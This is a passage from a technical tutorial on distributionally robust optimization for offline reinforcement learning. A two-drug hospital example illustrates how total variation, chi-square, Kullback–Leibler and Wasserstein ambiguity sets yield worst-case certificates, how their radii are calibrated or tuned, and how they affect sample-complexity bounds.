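where $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest values. At the radius of 0.6, the best cap is 5. The capped average is then 4 and the penalty 3, which again gives 1. Because the dual is a maximum, any cap gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, so a learner that searches carelessly gets a certificate that is too low, never one that is too high.

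A total variation set includes distributions that give probability to outcomes missing from the data, so $v_{\min}$ is the minimum over all states. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a restricted version in which the adversary can use only outcomes that have occurred, which can make the worst case less severe.

### Chi-square

With the empirical distribution in the denominator, the chi-square set contains every $Q$ with

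$$\sum_i\frac{(q_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}\le\rho .$$

To solve the adversary's problem, write $q_i=\hat p_i(1+u_i)$, so that $u_i$ is the relative change in the weight of outcome $i$. Since the weights still add up to one, the changes average zero under $\hat P$, and the constraint says that their squares average at most $\rho$. The new average value equals the old one plus the covariance between $u$ and $v$. A covariance cannot be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives a worst case of

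$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[v]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(v)} .$$

The adversary reaches it with $u_i=-\sqrt{\rho/\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(v)}\,\big(v_i-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[v]\big)$. Outcomes with above-average values lose weight and those with below-average values gain it, in proportion to their distance from the average.

The value of the next state has variance 15.25 under drug A and 11 under drug B, so with a radius of $3.84/n$ the worst cases are $6.5-0.34=6.16$ and $8-0.92=7.08$. Since 3.84 is the square of 1.96, these are the lower ends of the usual approximate 95% confidence intervals for the two averages.

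The formula is valid only while all the weights stay positive. For the best outcome, this requires $\sqrt{\rho}\,(v_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[v])$ to be at most the standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the equivalent condition as a minimum on the sample variance. Both drugs meet it easily. If 49 of 50 records had value 5 and the remaining one had value 100, the formula would give 3.2 at the same radius, which is lower than any outcome on record. The adversary can at most reduce the weight of the 100 record to zero, so the true worst case is 5.

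For such cases Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a dual that again caps the good outcomes:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[v_\alpha]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(v_\alpha)}\Big\},\qquad v_\alpha=\min(v,\alpha).$$

With $S$ states, they put the computing time for this dual, and for the one for total variation, at the order of $S\log S$.

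A learner could subtract the standard deviation without an adversary. Apart from the problem with lucky records, this usually makes the best decision much harder to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising a mean and variance together can be NP-hard even when the loss is convex in the decision, whereas taking the worst case over a set preserves convexity. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) therefore uses the worst case as a convex substitute for a variance penalty. On several classification tasks, this method did better on test data than minimising the average training loss.

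### Kullback–Leibler

For the set $\{Q:D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le\rho\}$, the adversary can be thought of as paying a price $\alpha$ for each unit of divergence. It then minimises

$$\sum_i q_iv_i+\alpha\Big(\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}-\rho\Big).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights required to add up to one, gives

$$q_i=\frac{\hat p_i\,e^{-v_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j\hat p_j\,e^{-v_j/\alpha}} .$$

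This is called exponential tilting. Each unit by which one outcome is worse than another multiplies its relative weight by $e^{1/\alpha}$. Substituting these weights back leaves a search over the price alone:

$$\max_{\alpha>0}\;\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-v/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\rho\Big\}.$$

When the radius is small, the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint is large, and the adversary tilts the empirical distribution only slightly. As the radius grows, the multiplier falls and the weight concentrates on the worst recorded outcome. The weights can become tiny but never negative, so positivity doesn't need a separate check.

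For nearby distributions, the chi-square divergence is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a chi-square radius of $3.84/n$ corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler radius of $1.92/n$. The optimal multiplier on the divergence constraint is then about 45 for drug A and 13.3 for drug B. For drug B, the tilt multiplies the weight of critical relative to mild by $e^{10/13.3}$, or about 2.1. The worst-case values are 6.16 for drug A and 7.03 for drug B, almost the same as for chi-square.

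Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses and a small radius $\rho$, every sufficiently smooth divergence leads to approximately the same penalty, a multiple of the standard deviation. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. If the value is normally distributed, this formula is exact at any radius, and the adversary shifts the whole distribution downwards without changing its width.

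### Wasserstein

In a Wasserstein set, the adversary moves the outcomes themselves. Its dual puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of distance:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\min_z\big(v(z)+\lambda\lVert z-Z\rVert\big)\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

The adversary moves each record $Z$ to the point $z$ that minimizes the value $v(z)$ plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance moved. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem implies that the adversary can lower the average value by at most $L\rho$, where $L$, the *Lipschitz constant* of $v$, is the most that $v$ changes per unit of distance. The dual gives the same bound at $\lambda=L$, because moving a record then never lowers $v$ by more than the penalty. Kuhn and colleagues show that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound if outcomes may lie anywhere in space and $v$ is concave, meaning that it falls more and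 more steeply in the bad direction.

Suppose the value falls by 0.1 for each point of blood pressure above 120, and all recorded readings are above 120. With a radius of 2 points, the adversary can lower the average value by at most 0.2. It can reach that limit by raising every patient's pressure by 2 points, or by raising the pressure of one patient in a hundred by 200 points. If the value fell more steeply at higher pressures, the adversary could lower the average more by moving fewer patients further. There may then be no worst distribution, because the adversary can always lower the average a little more by moving a smaller share of patients even further.

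A worst distribution exists if the readings have a fixed upper limit. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result of Gao and Kleywegt that, with $n$ records, some worst distribution has at most $n+1$ points. The adversary can therefore produce the worst case by moving every record whole except at most one, which it splits between two destinations.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest part of the value function, even if no patient is near it. Kuhn and colleagues also note that computing it can be NP-hard, even for some convex losses. If the set instead limits the average *squared* distance that records move, long moves count for more. For smooth value functions and a small radius, the adversary then lowers the average value by about the radius times the root-mean-square slope at the recorded points. A stricter version allows no record to move further than $\rho$. Its worst case is the average,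 over the records, of the lowest value within that distance. Adversarial training of neural networks minimises the same kind of quantity by training the network on the most harmful small change to each input.

These results depend on how the learner measures distance between states. If mild, severe and critical lie on a line, one step apart, the value falls by 5 per step, and a radius of 0.1 lowers either drug's average by 0.5. If every pair of states is one step apart, the same radius lowers it by 1, because the Wasserstein set is then the total variation set. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of distance as a way to build in knowledge of the task, such as how far a robot arm must travel, and lists a badly specified cost function among the reasons such methods fail.

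### One dataset, two choices

The table shows the distributions the adversary picks for each drug. The total variation radii are 0.083 and 0.262, the chi-square radius is $3.84/n$, and the Kullback–Leibler radius is $1.92/n$.

| Drug and distribution | Mild (10) | Severe (5) | Critical (0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, observed | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 6.50 |
| A, total variation | 0.417 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 5.67 |
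| A, chi-square | 0.461 | 0.310 | 0.229 | 6.16 |
| A, Kullback–Leibler | 0.461 | 0.309 | 0.230 | 6.16 |
| B, observed | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 8.00 |
| B, total variation | 0.438 | 0.200 | 0.362 | 5.38 |
| B, chi-square | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 7.08 |
| B, Kullback–Leibler | 0.582 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 7.03 |

The total variation learner prescribes drug A, and the other two prescribe drug B. All three have the same records and follow the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from their confidence sets.

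The total variation and chi-square sets favor different drugs partly because they differ in size. The total variation radii come from a bound that holds at any sample size and covers all six state-action pairs at once. The chi-square radius, $3.84/n$, relies on a large-sample approximation and is calibrated for a single average. In large samples, a chi-square set of this size contains the true three-outcome distribution only about 85% of the time. Cutting both total variation radii by a sixth would make drug B the better choice under those sets. The chi-square radius would have to grow to about $26/n$ to make drug A the better choice.

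The shape of the set matters too. Raising the chi-square radius to $9.57/n$ gives approximately 95% confidence for all six combinations together, the same target as for total variation, and drug B still leads, by 6.55 to 5.96. Total variation penalizes drug B heavily because it lets the adversary add as much probability to a rare outcome as to a common one, and so raise the critical share from 10% to 36%. If that were the true share, a hospital with 50 records would see five or fewer critical patients only about three times in 100,000. The chi-square divergence divides by the observed frequency, so adding probability to a rare outcome increases the divergence more than adding the same amount to a common one. The distribution that total variation allows for drug B has a chi-square divergence of $39/n$, ten times the radius used in the table.

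Wang and Zou also point out that the penalty grows linearly with a total variation radius but with the square root of a chi-square radius. Since the first radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the second like $1/n$, both penalties fall at the same rate as data accumulate. However, the total variation penalty is proportional to the full range of values, while the chi-square penalty is proportional to their standard deviation. If 99% of patients on some drug became mild and 1% critical, the range would still be 10 but the standard deviation only about 1.

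This example does not show that chi-square is the better distance. Its radius relies on an approximation that may be poor with only five critical patients on record, and a chi-square set centred on the empirical distribution excludes any outcome that has not yet occurred. A hospital that compares the drugs by their worst cases is also relying on how the set was built, and should check whether another reasonable set would reverse the decision.

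### The certificate and its proof

Write $\underline R(\pi)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,Q)$ for the worst-case value of a policy $\pi$, and let $P$ be the true kernel. Under containment the minimum runs over $P$ as well, so

$$R(\pi,P)\;\ge\;\underline R(\pi)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every policy at once, so the certificate avoids the optimizer's curse. A separate 95% bound for each of a million policies would fail for tens of thousands of them on average, and a learner that picks the highest bound would tend to pick one of the failures. Here, all the bounds hold if a single event does. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use *reliability* to mean the probability that a certificate holds.

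A true lower bound may still be useless, as zero would be for the hospital. To show that the learner also chooses well, compare its policy $\hat\pi$, which has the highest worst-case value, with any other policy $\pi^{\circ}$. Under containment,

$$\begin{aligned}
R(\pi^{\circ},P)-R(\hat\pi,P)&\le R(\pi^{\circ},P)-\underline R(\hat\pi)\\
&\le R(\pi^{\circ},P)-\underline R(\pi^{\circ})\\
&\le \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi^{\circ},Q)-\min_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi^{\circ},Q).
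\end{aligned}$$

The first step uses the certificate of $\hat\pi$. The second holds because no policy has a higher worst-case value than $\hat\pi$, and the third uses containment again. The last line is the *width* of the set at the comparator, the gap between the best and worst values of $\pi^{\circ}$ over the set.

In the total variation example, the learner chose drug A. The most favourable distribution for drug B moves all of its critical patients and some of its severe ones to mild, which gives an average of 9.81. The width at drug B is therefore $9.81-5.38=4.43$, and the learner loses at most that much by not choosing B. With 5,000 records of drug B at the same frequencies, the width would be 0.52, and the learner would choose B.

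The bound does not depend on the set's width at other policies. The set can be very wide for treatments that the doctors rarely used, and the learner will still do nearly as well as any policy whose value the data determine closely. This is the formal advantage of pessimism over trusting the empirical kernel. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) makes the same argument for costs and points out a drawback. The bound does not grow with the number of decisions, but a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution typically depends on the dimension of the uncertain quantity.

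The worst-case guarantee does not ensure good average performance. If the observed frequencies are exactly right, choosing drug A loses 1.5 in value per patient, even though the certificate of 5.67 still holds. A hospital with a well-founded prior belief about the two drugs might do better by averaging over plausible kernels than by preparing for the worst one. The certificate also bounds only the expected value, not each patient's outcome. Even under the most favourable distribution in the total variation set, about 12% of patients on drug A would be critical a week later.

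The certificate holds only for distributions inside the set. Suppose the illness changes after the records were made, and the shares for drug A become 0.4 mild, 0.2 severe and 0.4 critical. The average value is then 5, well below the certificate. With 50,000 old records instead of 500, the radius would shrink to 0.008 and the certificate would rise to 6.42, even further above the average for new patients.

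## How small the set can be

A certificate is correct whenever the chosen policy's worst-case value over the ambiguity set is no higher than its true value. This always holds if the set contains the true distribution, but it can also hold when the true distribution lies outside the set.

In the 500 records for drug A, 50% of patients were mild, 30% severe and 20% critical a week later. If the true shares are 52%, 26% and 22%, their chi-square divergence from the observed shares is about $4.07/n$, so the true distribution lies just outside the set of radius $3.84/n$. But the error in the observed shares doesn't affect the average value, because the extra mild and critical patients cancel out. The true average is still 6.5, so the certificate of 6.16 is a valid lower bound. In large samples, a set of this radius contains the true distribution about 85% of the time, while its lower bound on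 a single drug's average holds about 97.5% of the time. A radius of $2.71/n$ is enough for a 95% lower bound, and that set contains the true distribution only about 74% of the time.

Petrik and Russell prove the corresponding result for a process with many steps. Let $\hat v$ be the worst-case value function of a policy $\pi$, and suppose that at every state $s$, with $a=\pi(s)$,

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} q^{\top}\hat v\;\le\;p_{s,a}^{\top}\hat v,$$

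where $p_{s,a}$ is the true distribution of the next state. The robust Bellman update replaces each state's value with the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the lowest average next value over the set. When the set is rectangular, this update leaves $\hat v$ unchanged, so an update with the true kernel can only raise $\hat v$. A second true update can only raise it further, and repeated updates converge to the policy's true value function. Therefore $\hat v$ is a lower bound at every state. The condition concerns one function, $\hat v$, whereas containment gives the same inequality for every function at once.

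The learner chooses the policy after seeing the data, which makes the chosen policy's bound less reliable. Suppose ten treatments are equally good, each has its own records, and the learner picks the one with the highest 95% lower bound. That bound exceeds the treatment's true value if any of the ten bounds is too high, which happens about 40% of the time. A union bound fixes this by allowing each treatment a failure probability of 0.5%, which raises the radius from $2.71/n$ to about $6.6/n$. A million candidate decisions would need about $28/n$, if the normal approximation were accurate that far into the tail. Containing a distribution over 100 outcomes with 95% probability takes about $123/n$, so a learner with a limited list of policies can use a much smaller set than containment requires. Wang and Zou's chi-square sets for offline reinforcement learning take advantage of the same difference.

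### Calibrating the set for an average

The figure of 3.84 comes from *empirical likelihood*, a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. For each candidate average $\tau$, the method finds the smallest divergence from the empirical distribution at which some reweighting of the data has that average. For the chi-square divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier gives

$$\pi_n(\tau)=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[v]-\tau\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(v)},$$

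as long as all the weights stay positive. With a radius of $r/n$, the true average lies between the lowest and highest averages in the set exactly when $n\,\pi_n$ at the true average is at most $r$. That quantity is the square of the usual standardised error, so in large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, however many outcomes there are. Its 95% point is 3.84. Containment involves all the outcome probabilities, which is why it needs $k-1$ degrees of freedom for $k$ outcomes.

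Kuhn and colleagues describe how Lam, and later Duchi and others, extended this calibration to the optimal value of a whole decision problem. One degree of freedom is still enough under regularity conditions, but these typically include a unique best decision, and the ten tied treatments don't have one.

The guarantee is also asymptotic, and it can fail badly when some outcomes are rare. Suppose 99% of patients on some drug become mild, with value 10, and 1% become critical, with value 0, so the true average is 9.9. About 61% of datasets with 50 records contain no critical patient. A chi-square set around the empirical distribution only reweights observed outcomes, so the certificate from these datasets is 10, which is above the true average. A bound with a nominal confidence level of 97.5% therefore holds only 39% of the time.

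Designing the set better helps only up to a point. Van Parys and others, as reported by Kuhn and colleagues, show that when a learner's failure probability must fall as $e^{-rn}$, the Kullback–Leibler set $\{Q:D(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)\le r\}$ gives the least conservative certificate in the large-sample limit. Because this requirement keeps the radius $r$ fixed as data accumulate, the robust value never converges to the true optimum. Bennouna and Van Parys recover convergence by letting the failure probability fall more slowly.

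### A Wasserstein radius that ignores most of the distribution

For continuous data, dropping containment helps even more. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where containment needs $n^{-1/m}$ in $m>2$ dimensions. The result is stated for losses, so the adversary raises the average. With high probability,

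$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]\;\le\;\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]+\epsilon_n$$

for every loss $f$ in a given class at once, where $p$ is between 1 and 2 and the remainder $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$.

The reason is that an average is much easier to estimate than a distribution. Suppose a fixed loss on the unit cube changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With 5,000 samples, the average loss in the data has at most a 5% chance of falling more than 0.017 below the true average, by Hoeffding's inequality, in any number of dimensions. The containment radius for nine dimensions was 0.72. Most of that radius is needed to cover errors in fine detail that hardly affect the average of any one smooth function.

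The adversary must still be able to turn the small radius into a large enough penalty. For $p=1$, it can reach the full Lipschitz penalty if the outcome space is unbounded and the loss is steepest far from the data, but on a bounded cube it may be unable to move probability mass far enough. For $p=2$, the root-mean-square slope of the loss determines the penalty to within $\hbar\rho^2$, where $\hbar$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. This error is of order $1/n$ when $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

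Gao's bound also requires conditions on the tails of the true distribution and on the complexity of the class of losses. It applies only to losses in that class. A certificate has to allow for $\epsilon_n$ as well as the worst case. In reinforcement learning, the function being averaged is a value function estimated from the same data, so the class would have to include every value function the learner might produce. A flexible neural network makes that class large, which increases the constants in the bound.

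Blanchet and others had earlier obtained the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate with a different rule, *robust Wasserstein profile inference*. It chooses the smallest radius at which the ball probably contains at least one distribution whose best decision is also the best decision under the true distribution. This gives a confidence region for the optimal decision, but Gao points out that the result is only asymptotic, with the dimension held fixed. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this rule to set its radius and also relies on a large-sample approximation.

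A radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ also makes the effect of robustness similar in size to sampling error. According to Kuhn and colleagues, who summarise work by Blanchet and Shapiro, a radius that shrinks faster has a negligible effect compared with the noise in the data, and a learner that uses it behaves like one that uses the empirical distribution alone. If the radius shrinks more slowly, as the containment radius does in high dimensions, the adversary's influence dominates the noise.

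### Sets shaped by the value function

Petrik and Russell take a Bayesian approach. The learner starts with a prior distribution over transition kernels and updates it with the data. For each state and action, their simpler method finds the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that contains the true distribution with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. This ball, called a *credible region*, is still meant to contain the true distribution, but its size comes from the posterior instead of a concentration bound that must hold for every possible distribution.

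Their second method does not require the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution. For a known value function $v$, let $g$ be the number that $p_{s,a}^{\top}v$ exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. An ambiguity set gives a valid lower bound for $v$ exactly when it includes a distribution under which the average of $v$ is at most $g$, so a set containing only one such distribution is enough.

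One published example shows how much the choice of set can matter. Ten recorded transitions from one state went to three next states in counts of 3, 2 and 5, and the prior is uniform. Suppose only the third state has any value, which is 1, and the learner wants 90% confidence. The set based on Hoeffding's inequality has an L1 radius of 0.94 and gives a certificate, or lower bound on the average value of the next state, of 0.03. The certificate is about 0.21 for the credible region and about 0.29 for a set designed for this value function. The true average is 0.5.

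In a full decision process, the set and the worst-case value function depend on each other. Petrik and Russell handle this with an iterative method called RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". RSVF builds the smallest L1 ball that is valid for a short list of candidate value functions, then solves the robust problem. If the ball is not valid for the resulting value function, RSVF adds that function to the list and repeats the process. This may never finish, so Petrik and Russell switch to credible regions after 100 rounds. Intersecting the ideal sets for all value functions is not a good alternative, because the intersection is usually too small to give a valid bound.

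On the earlier problem with five next states, certificates from the credible regions and the Hoeffding sets never failed. Those from RSVF were the tightest of the three and failed about 5% of the time, the most a 95% guarantee allows. In two complete decision processes, RSVF again had the tightest certificates, but none of the methods ever failed, so even its sets were larger than necessary. Some of the excess size probably comes from the union bound over states and actions, and some from the rectangular sets, which let the adversary make the most harmful error in every state at once. The experiments also gave every state the same number of samples, which avoids the problem of poor data coverage.

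A Bayesian guarantee averages over the posterior distribution of the kernel. The chosen policy is fixed once the data are fixed, so the optimizer's curse does no harm if the prior is right. Petrik and Russell state that RSVF does not work when a frequentist guarantee is required, meaning one that holds for any fixed true kernel over repeated datasets.

The prior matters most where data are scarce. If none of 500 patients died, a prior that adds one imaginary record for each of three outcomes puts the 95% upper limit for the death rate at 0.6%. If the prior adds only a hundredth of a record for death, the limit falls below one in 100,000, and the patient data cannot show which prior is better.

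Knowing in advance how the states' values are ordered can also shrink a frequentist set. Petrik and Russell use this knowledge to replace $2^S$ in the L1 radius with $S$. When the order is known, the expected value depends only on the probabilities of nested events such as "severe or worse", and there are far fewer of these than all possible events. With 100 states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius falls by about 59%. In a hospital, such an order may be easy to defend when the state describes only the severity of an illness, but harder when it also includes side effects and other conditions.

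### Aiming at a quantile of the return

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid building a set explicitly. Their target is the *percentile criterion*, which looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ such that the posterior probability of doing at least that well is $1-\delta$. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so they apply a quantile at each step:

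$$(\mathcal{T}v)(s)=\max_a\;\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^{\top}(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is a random draw from the posterior, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, the *value at risk*, is the level that the quantity in brackets reaches or exceeds with probability $1-\alpha$. In practice, the learner draws many kernels from the posterior, computes the one-step return under each, and takes the $\alpha$-quantile. Repeating the update converges to a unique value function. If $\alpha=\delta/S$, then with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, this function is a lower bound on the policy's value at every state.

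The update is equivalent to a robust problem whose ambiguity set changes with the value function. In one example, a single step has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior over their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. At 80% confidence, the credible region gives a certificate of 0.025. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17 for the quantile, but an exact calculation gives 0.15, which is six times the credible region's certificate.

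The gap grows with the number of states. Lobo and colleagues show that, when the posterior is approximately normal, any credible region must extend further than their implicit set in some direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator contains the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a chi-square distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom and the denominator is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha=0.05$, the factor is about 1.5 for three states and 6.7 for 100.

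They compared the methods on a swimmer in a river, a stock-ordering problem and the control of a pest population. The table gives the fifth percentile of each policy's return, where higher is better.

| Method | River | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at each step | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
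| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The Hoeffding sets did much worse than the others on all three tasks, and in the inventory problem they led to a policy that earned nothing. The advantage over credible regions was less consistent. On the river task it was well within the margin of error, and in the inventory problem, weighting the states in the L1 distance closed nearly all of the gap. All the test kernels came from the same posterior that the Bayesian methods used for training, so the experiment could not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

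### Tuning the radius

Many users skip these calculations and tune the radius instead. In *K-fold cross-validation*, the learner divides the data into $K$ parts, trains on all but one, and scores each candidate radius on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and keeps the radius with the best average score.

The radius chosen by validation tends to be smaller than the one containment requires, because validation selects for good average performance, which often requires less caution than a reliable certificate. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) varied the radius from 0.0001 to 1 with 10, 100 and 500 training samples. As the radius grew, performance on new data rose and then fell, and it peaked at smaller radii than those with the most reliable certificates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) therefore tracks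 three radii separately as the sample grows: the cross-validated one, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one whose bound holds in at least 95% of trials.

A tuned radius loses the stated confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this clear by separating radii chosen for containment from those chosen by validation. If tuning reduced the chi-square radius for one fixed drug from $3.84/n$ to $0.1/n$, the worst-case value would be a valid lower bound about 62% of the time instead of 97.5%, though the policy might still be excellent.

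Some recent methods instead tune the radius for reliability. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks the radius by how often the certificate holds across a fixed collection of data batches. It solves for a new decision at every candidate radius, because a larger radius also changes the decision and might not make the certificate hold more often. If no candidate meets the target, it keeps doubling the largest one. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the centre and another to predict the radius, then adjusts the radius by split conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the errors on held-out cases. The calibration is valid in finite samples if new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, an assumption that deployment shift breaks.

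*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) sets the radius with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the empirical distribution, measures how far each lies from the original, and takes a high quantile of those distances. The radius adapts to the data, but an outcome missing from the records is also missing from every resample, so the bootstrap underestimates the risk of death when none of 500 recorded patients died.

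Testing many radii also takes computing time: 20 radii with five folds means solving 100 robust problems. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead solves one fully robust problem and one ordinary problem per fold, then tunes a weighted average of the two decisions. This takes much less computing time, but the weight does not correspond to a set with a known probability of containing the true distribution.

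A learner can recover a confidence level by splitting the data, using one half to choose a policy with any radius and the other half to certify that policy alone. If the hospital chose drug B from 25 of its 50 records and found the same frequencies in the other 25, the approximate 95% lower bound would be 6.91. If it had chosen drug B in advance, it could have used all 50 records, and the bound would have been 7.23.

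Validation is harder in offline reinforcement learning than in prediction. A held-out patient file can be used to score any prediction about that patient, but it records the outcome only of the treatment the patient received. Scoring a new policy over many weeks therefore requires another estimate from the old data, with its own sampling error and the same gaps in coverage. Petrik and Russell list the difficulty of evaluating a policy without a simulator among the field's main challenges. Trials on real patients would settle which radius to use, but an offline learner cannot run them safely. The held-out records also come from the old environment, so they cannot be used to determine how large a radius deployment shift would require.

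## Offline reinforcement learning with finitely many states

The radius for each treatment depends on how many records it has, which depends on what the doctors prescribed. A theorem on how much data a learner needs in total has to include a measure of how the records compare with the policy the learner is meant to match.

### Covering one good policy

The concentrability coefficient makes this comparison. For a target policy $\pi$ with occupancy distribution $d^{\pi}$, and records drawn from a data distribution $\mu$, it is

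$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

In the two-state hospital with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose 60% of the records show mild patients on drug A, 10% mild patients on drug B, 29% severe patients on A and 1% severe patients on B. A patient who starts severe and always takes A spends 74% of the discounted time mild and 26% severe. The ratios are $0.74/0.60=1.23$ and $0.26/0.29=0.90$, so $C=1.23$ for this policy. Under a policy that gives B to severe patients, half of whom improve each week, severe patients on B account for 30% of the discounted time but 1% of the records, so $C=30$. $C$ is never below 1, because both distributions add up to one.

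Older theorems required one bound on this ratio to hold for every policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, required only that the ratio be finite for the optimal policy. Under this condition, a hospital whose best policy is always to prescribe A has nearly ideal data, even though its records of B are poor.

A naive learner, which trusts the empirical distribution, can fail on such data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two treatments and a single decision. Treatment 1 has a true average reward of 1 and $N-1$ records, while treatment 2 has a true average of 0 and one record. Each recorded reward includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Almost all the data concern the better treatment, so $C$ is close to 1. But the naive learner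 picks treatment 2 whenever its single recorded reward exceeds the recorded average for treatment 1, which happens about 16% of the time however large $N$ is.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty of $\sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)/n}$ from the average of a treatment with $n$ records, where $A$ is the number of treatments. With 1,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.10 for treatment 1 and 3.19 for treatment 2. The learner picks treatment 2 only if its single record exceeds about 4.1, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

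The general bound follows from the earlier argument about width. When all the confidence intervals hold, the learner loses at most twice the penalty on the best treatment. That treatment has about $N/C$ records, so the loss is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

once $N$ is at least $8C\log(2/\delta)$. The learner doesn't need to know $C$, and badly recorded alternatives affect the bound only through the logarithm.

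### Two ambiguity sets for the same records

Wang and Zou prove bounds of this kind for robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset has $N$ transitions drawn independently from $\mu$. The learner builds a rectangular set around the empirical kernel and solves the robust problem by value iteration, which repeats the robust Bellman update until the values converge. The learner assumes a reward of zero for any state-action pair that is not in the dataset.

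Their total variation set aims for containment. Its radius for a pair with $n$ records is

$$\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{\tfrac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{8n}}\Big\},$$

and a loss of at most $\epsilon$ relative to the target policy requires a dataset of order

$$\frac{S^2C}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

Their chi-square set gives up containment. It has radius $48\log\!\big(4SAN/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)/n$ and needs only

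$$\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

records, plus a minimum dataset size called the *burn-in cost*. These orders leave out constants and logarithms. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, they differ by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)=10{,}000$.

To see where the difference comes from, write $\underline V$ for the worst-case value that the learner calculates for its own policy $\hat\pi$. Its loss relative to the target policy $\pi$ splits into two terms:

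$$V^{\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}=\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi}-\underline V\big)}_{\Delta_1}+\underbrace{\big(\underline V-V^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\Delta_2}.$$

$\Delta_1$ measures how far the worst-case value falls below the target policy's true value, and $\Delta_2$ measures how far it exceeds the chosen policy's true value. Containment ensures that $\Delta_2$ is never positive, but it requires a large set, which makes $\Delta_1$ large. With the chi-square set, $\Delta_2$ can be positive, but Wang and Zou choose the radius so that the adversary's penalty cancels the main part of the estimation error in $\Delta_2$. The remaining error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, and the smaller set greatly reduces $\Delta_1$.

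The size of $\Delta_1$ is roughly the sum of the adversary's penalties along the target policy's path, or

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s}d(s)\,b(s),$$

where $b(s)$ is the penalty on the target action in state $s$, and $d(s)$ the share of time spent there. That action has at least about $N d(s)/C$ records. The total variation penalty is the radius times the range of values, so it is at most of order $\sqrt{S/n}\cdot 1/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting the number of records and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the $S$ states gives

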